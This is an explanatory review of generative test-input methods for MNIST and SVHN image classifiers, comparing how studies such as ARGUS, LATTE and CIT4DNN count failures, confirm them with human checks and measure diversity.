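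|---|---|---|
| Images that still show the seed's digit | 98 | 75 |
| Of these, images the model gets wrong | 19 | 19 |
| Images that have become another digit | 2 | 25 |
| Reported failures | 21 | 44 |

The last row matches ARGUS's error rates on LeNet5, 20.9% and 43.8%. In this example the error rate doubles even though the model makes no more mistakes. But ARGUS's published rates would look the same if 98 images had kept their digit at 0.3 and the model had misclassified 42 of them.

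LATTE's two oracles allow a rough check on its own images. Suppose that LeNet-4 changes its answer on a share $a$ of the images, LeNet-5 on a share $b$, and the two networks disagree on a share $d$. An image on which both switch to the same new answer adds to $a$ and $b$ but not to $d$. If only one network switches, the image adds to $d$ and to one of the other two. The share $s$ on which both switch to the same new answer therefore has an upper limit:

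$$s \le \frac{a+b-d}{2} = \frac{29.8 + 28.8 - 27.6}{2} = 15.5\%.$$

Both networks would normally classify a 4 that had plainly become a 9 as a 9, so such digits can account for at most a little over half of either network's changed answers. The rest are mistakes by at least one network, or images ambiguous enough that the networks disagree.

This limit is rough because the figures come from separate experiments with different seeds. It also holds only if the failure counts are averages per 10,000 images. If the higher LeNet-5 count elsewhere in the LATTE paper (over 4,300) is correct, the limit rises to about 23% of images.

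Ambiguity probably accounts for a good part of the remainder. Duan and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's confidences along paths from seed to anchor. The entropy rose in the middle and then levelled off towards the anchor. If the images were turning into clear digits of the anchor's class, it should have fallen again.

### Counting true failures

A fairer score would count only the reported failures that people confirm:

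$$\text{true failures} = \text{inputs generated} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{confirmed share}.$$

The confirmed share is the proportion of reported failures that are valid and still show the seed's class. Suppose method A has an error rate of 45% and people confirm 40% of its failures. It then finds 18 true failures per 100 inputs. If method B has an error rate of 20% and people confirm 95% of its failures, it finds 19. B finds slightly more true failures even though its error rate is less than half of A's, and people have to check 20 images instead of 45.

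The same arithmetic applies to two settings of one generator. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies ARGUS's error rate on LeNet5 by about 2.1. If people would confirm 90% of the failures at 0.1, they would need to confirm more than 43% at 0.3 for the larger setting to produce more true failures. Nobody has published either percentage for ARGUS.

Maryam and colleagues did collect the numbers needed, for one search loop with three generative models. These are some of their results with the smaller and larger starting steps:

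| Task | Generative model | Starting step | Reported failures | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GAN | Smaller | 8 | 5 |
| MNIST | Diffusion model | Smaller | 44 | 6 |
| MNIST | VAE | Larger | 99 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | Larger | 96 | 42 |
| SVHN | Diffusion model | Smaller | 66 | 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion model | Larger | 95 | 4 |

With the smaller step on MNIST, the diffusion model produced more than five times as many reported failures as the GAN, but people confirmed only one more. With the larger step, the VAE produced a few more reported failures than the GAN but fewer confirmed ones. On house numbers, the diffusion model produced 29 more reported failures with the larger step than with the smaller one, but 11 fewer confirmed ones.

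The overall confirmed share is only slightly lower with the larger step, but it is lower still among the extra failures. Across all tasks and models, the larger step added 389 reported failures and 92 confirmed ones. Most of that gain came from MNIST, where the smaller step had found very few failures. On the other four tasks, the larger step added 163 reported failures and only 15 confirmed ones. Some of this may be chance, since the search took random steps and two people judged each image.

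A team can estimate the confirmed share by checking a random sample of failures. If people check $n$ failures and confirm a share $c$, the standard error is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. With 100 checks per method, A's estimate would be 18 true failures per 100 inputs, with a standard error of 2.2, and B's would be 19, with a standard error of 0.4. These estimates are too imprecise to show which method is better, but they would show that A's apparent lead of 45 to 20 disappears after checking. The sample should cover many seeds, because images from one seed tend to either all keep their class or all lose it.

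The corrected count is slightly too low because it leaves out mistakes on images that changed class. If a 5 has become a clear 6 and the model answers "8", the model is wrong, but the count excludes this mistake because the image no longer shows the seed's digit.

### One result, several error rates

Even before this correction, published rates can't be ranked against each other because studies count different events and divide by different totals. The results below are all for MNIST.

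| Experiment | What counts | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUS, λ = 0.3, LeNet5 | Answer differs from the seed's label | Images generated | 43.8% |
| LATTE, LeNet-5 | Answer differs from the answer on the seed | Images generated | 28.8% |
| CIT4DNN, central 99% of codes | Two models disagree | Images generated | 5.2% |
| Maryam and colleagues, GAN, larger step | Answer differs from the seed's label | Usable seeds | 97.0% |
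| Truncation study, no truncation | Answer changed and annotators accept the image | Seeds tried | 2.2% |

The GAN's 97% is the share of searches that found a failure. Measured per generated image, as ARGUS's rate is, it would be 0.04%. The search generated 25 images per round and ran for an average of 107 rounds per seed, so its 96 failures came from about 266,000 images. Both rates are correct, and the lower one indicates how many images a tester would need to generate to find a failure.

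The 11 images confirmed in the truncation study, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, are 2.2% of the 504 seeds tried and 44% of the 25 failures that people checked. A higher value for the second rate would mean that more of the reported failures are real, whereas a higher value for ARGUS's rate, which is nearly identical at 43.8%, would mean only that there are more reported failures.

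LATTE's and ARGUS's rates are easier to compare, if the model also classified ARGUS's seeds correctly. CIT4DNN's rate can't be converted into either of the others, because two networks that each misclassify 10% of the images could disagree on between 0% of them, if they give the same wrong answers on the same images, and 20%, if they never fail on the same image.

Most of these difficulties would disappear if every paper reported five counts: seeds tried, images generated, queries to the model, reported failures, and failures that people confirmed. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they needed.

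### What the diversity measures miss

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* justifies diversity as a way to spare testers from sorting through redundant failures. Two failures are redundant if they have the same cause, so that one repair would fix both, but none of the measures tests whether failures share a cause.

ARGUS counts the distinct wrong labels that the model gives to images from one seed. This shows whether the failures all lead to the same wrong answer, but not how many images received each label. The count can also differ from the number of faults. A network that has trouble with thick strokes might misread thickened versions of one 4 as "9", "8" and "6", so one fault produces three labels. Two faults can also produce the same label, for example if the network misreads one version as "9" because it is thick and another because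 it leans.

For two networks, LATTE counts distinct pairs of answers, ignoring which network gave which answer. If LeNet-4 answers "4" and LeNet-5 answers "9" on one image, and they swap answers on the next, this counts as one pair, even though a different network may well be wrong each time.

Weissl and colleagues warn that a high label coverage score for Mimicry can be misleading, because adding noise to images also spreads the predictions across many labels. They therefore report label coverage together with the escape ratio.

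The truncation study uses LPIPS, which compares the images' appearance rather than the model's outputs. It can detect variety within one pair of classes, which label counts can't. But an average distance doesn't show whether the images form clusters. For example, eleven digits could consist of five near-copies of one image and six of another, with a distance of 0.35 between the groups. Of the 55 possible pairs, 30 join the two groups, so the average is $0.35 \times 30/55 = 0.19$, the same as for the eleven confirmed digits without truncation. LPIPS can also rise because of differences that don't affect the model, such as background colour.

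CIT4DNN's coverage describes the whole test set, including tests the models pass. It is the only one of these measures that can show which combinations of latent values a tester hasn't tried. But full coverage doesn't measure how many faults the failures represent.

A direct test would be to train a network with several planted faults, such as wrong labels on thick digits and on digits that lean left, and count how many each generator exposes. SINVAD's experiment with mixed-up labels did this with one fault at a time. Maryam and colleagues want to add the detection of planted faults to their search objectives. For natural faults, a team could sort the failures into groups, retrain on one group and see which of the others disappear, though retraining may also fix unrelated failures.

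### Which method for which purpose

ARGUS and LATTE are best suited to building a reusable test set. The researchers produced all of ARGUS's test sets within three hours, and testers need new ones only when the underlying data changes. Reuse saves even more work in labelling, because people can label every image in a fixed set once and use those labels for every later version of the model, whereas a search produces new images to check each time. With human labels, the tester can also drop the seed-label oracle and set aside the ambiguous images.

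LATTE is easier to adjust, but ARGUS probably keeps its images closer to their seeds. With either system, it makes sense to use hundreds of seeds and a fairly small $\lambda$.

Mimicry suits a tester who wants boundary images for one particular model. It makes more sense to score these images by how close they lie to the boundary than by how many failures the search reports. It also helps to check whether people hesitate between the two classes. If they see a clear 4 where the model scores two classes almost equally, the boundary is in the wrong place. The search needs many queries: Weissl and colleagues allowed 1.5 million for the 100 images they made per dataset. SINVAD takes less computation and is an option for simple images such as MNIST digits. The truncation study's binary search is better for a tester who wants confirmed mistakes instead of ambiguous images, because it stops at the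 smallest change it finds that flips the model's answer.

CIT4DNN is the obvious choice for rare inputs, since it is the only one of the five methods that lets the tester set how unusual a latent code should be. ARGUS and LATTE mix the codes of two real images and stay near the seed, so they are unlikely to produce kinds of input that are rare in the dataset. Testers should have people check a sample from the rarest band before treating the disagreements there as faults.

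A tester can compare models' accuracy on a fixed set of images labelled by people. The tester should choose the seeds without using any of these models, because seeds that one model is known to classify correctly give that model an advantage.

To find where two models differ, a tester can use SINVAD's two-network search or LATTE with its two-model oracle, then look at the images to see which model is wrong. The class escape rate, which Kang and colleagues used to detect mixed-up labels, is useful for comparing successive versions of one network. If 4s escape to "9" more often after an update, with the same seeds and VAE, repeating the search can help show whether the update or chance caused the increase.
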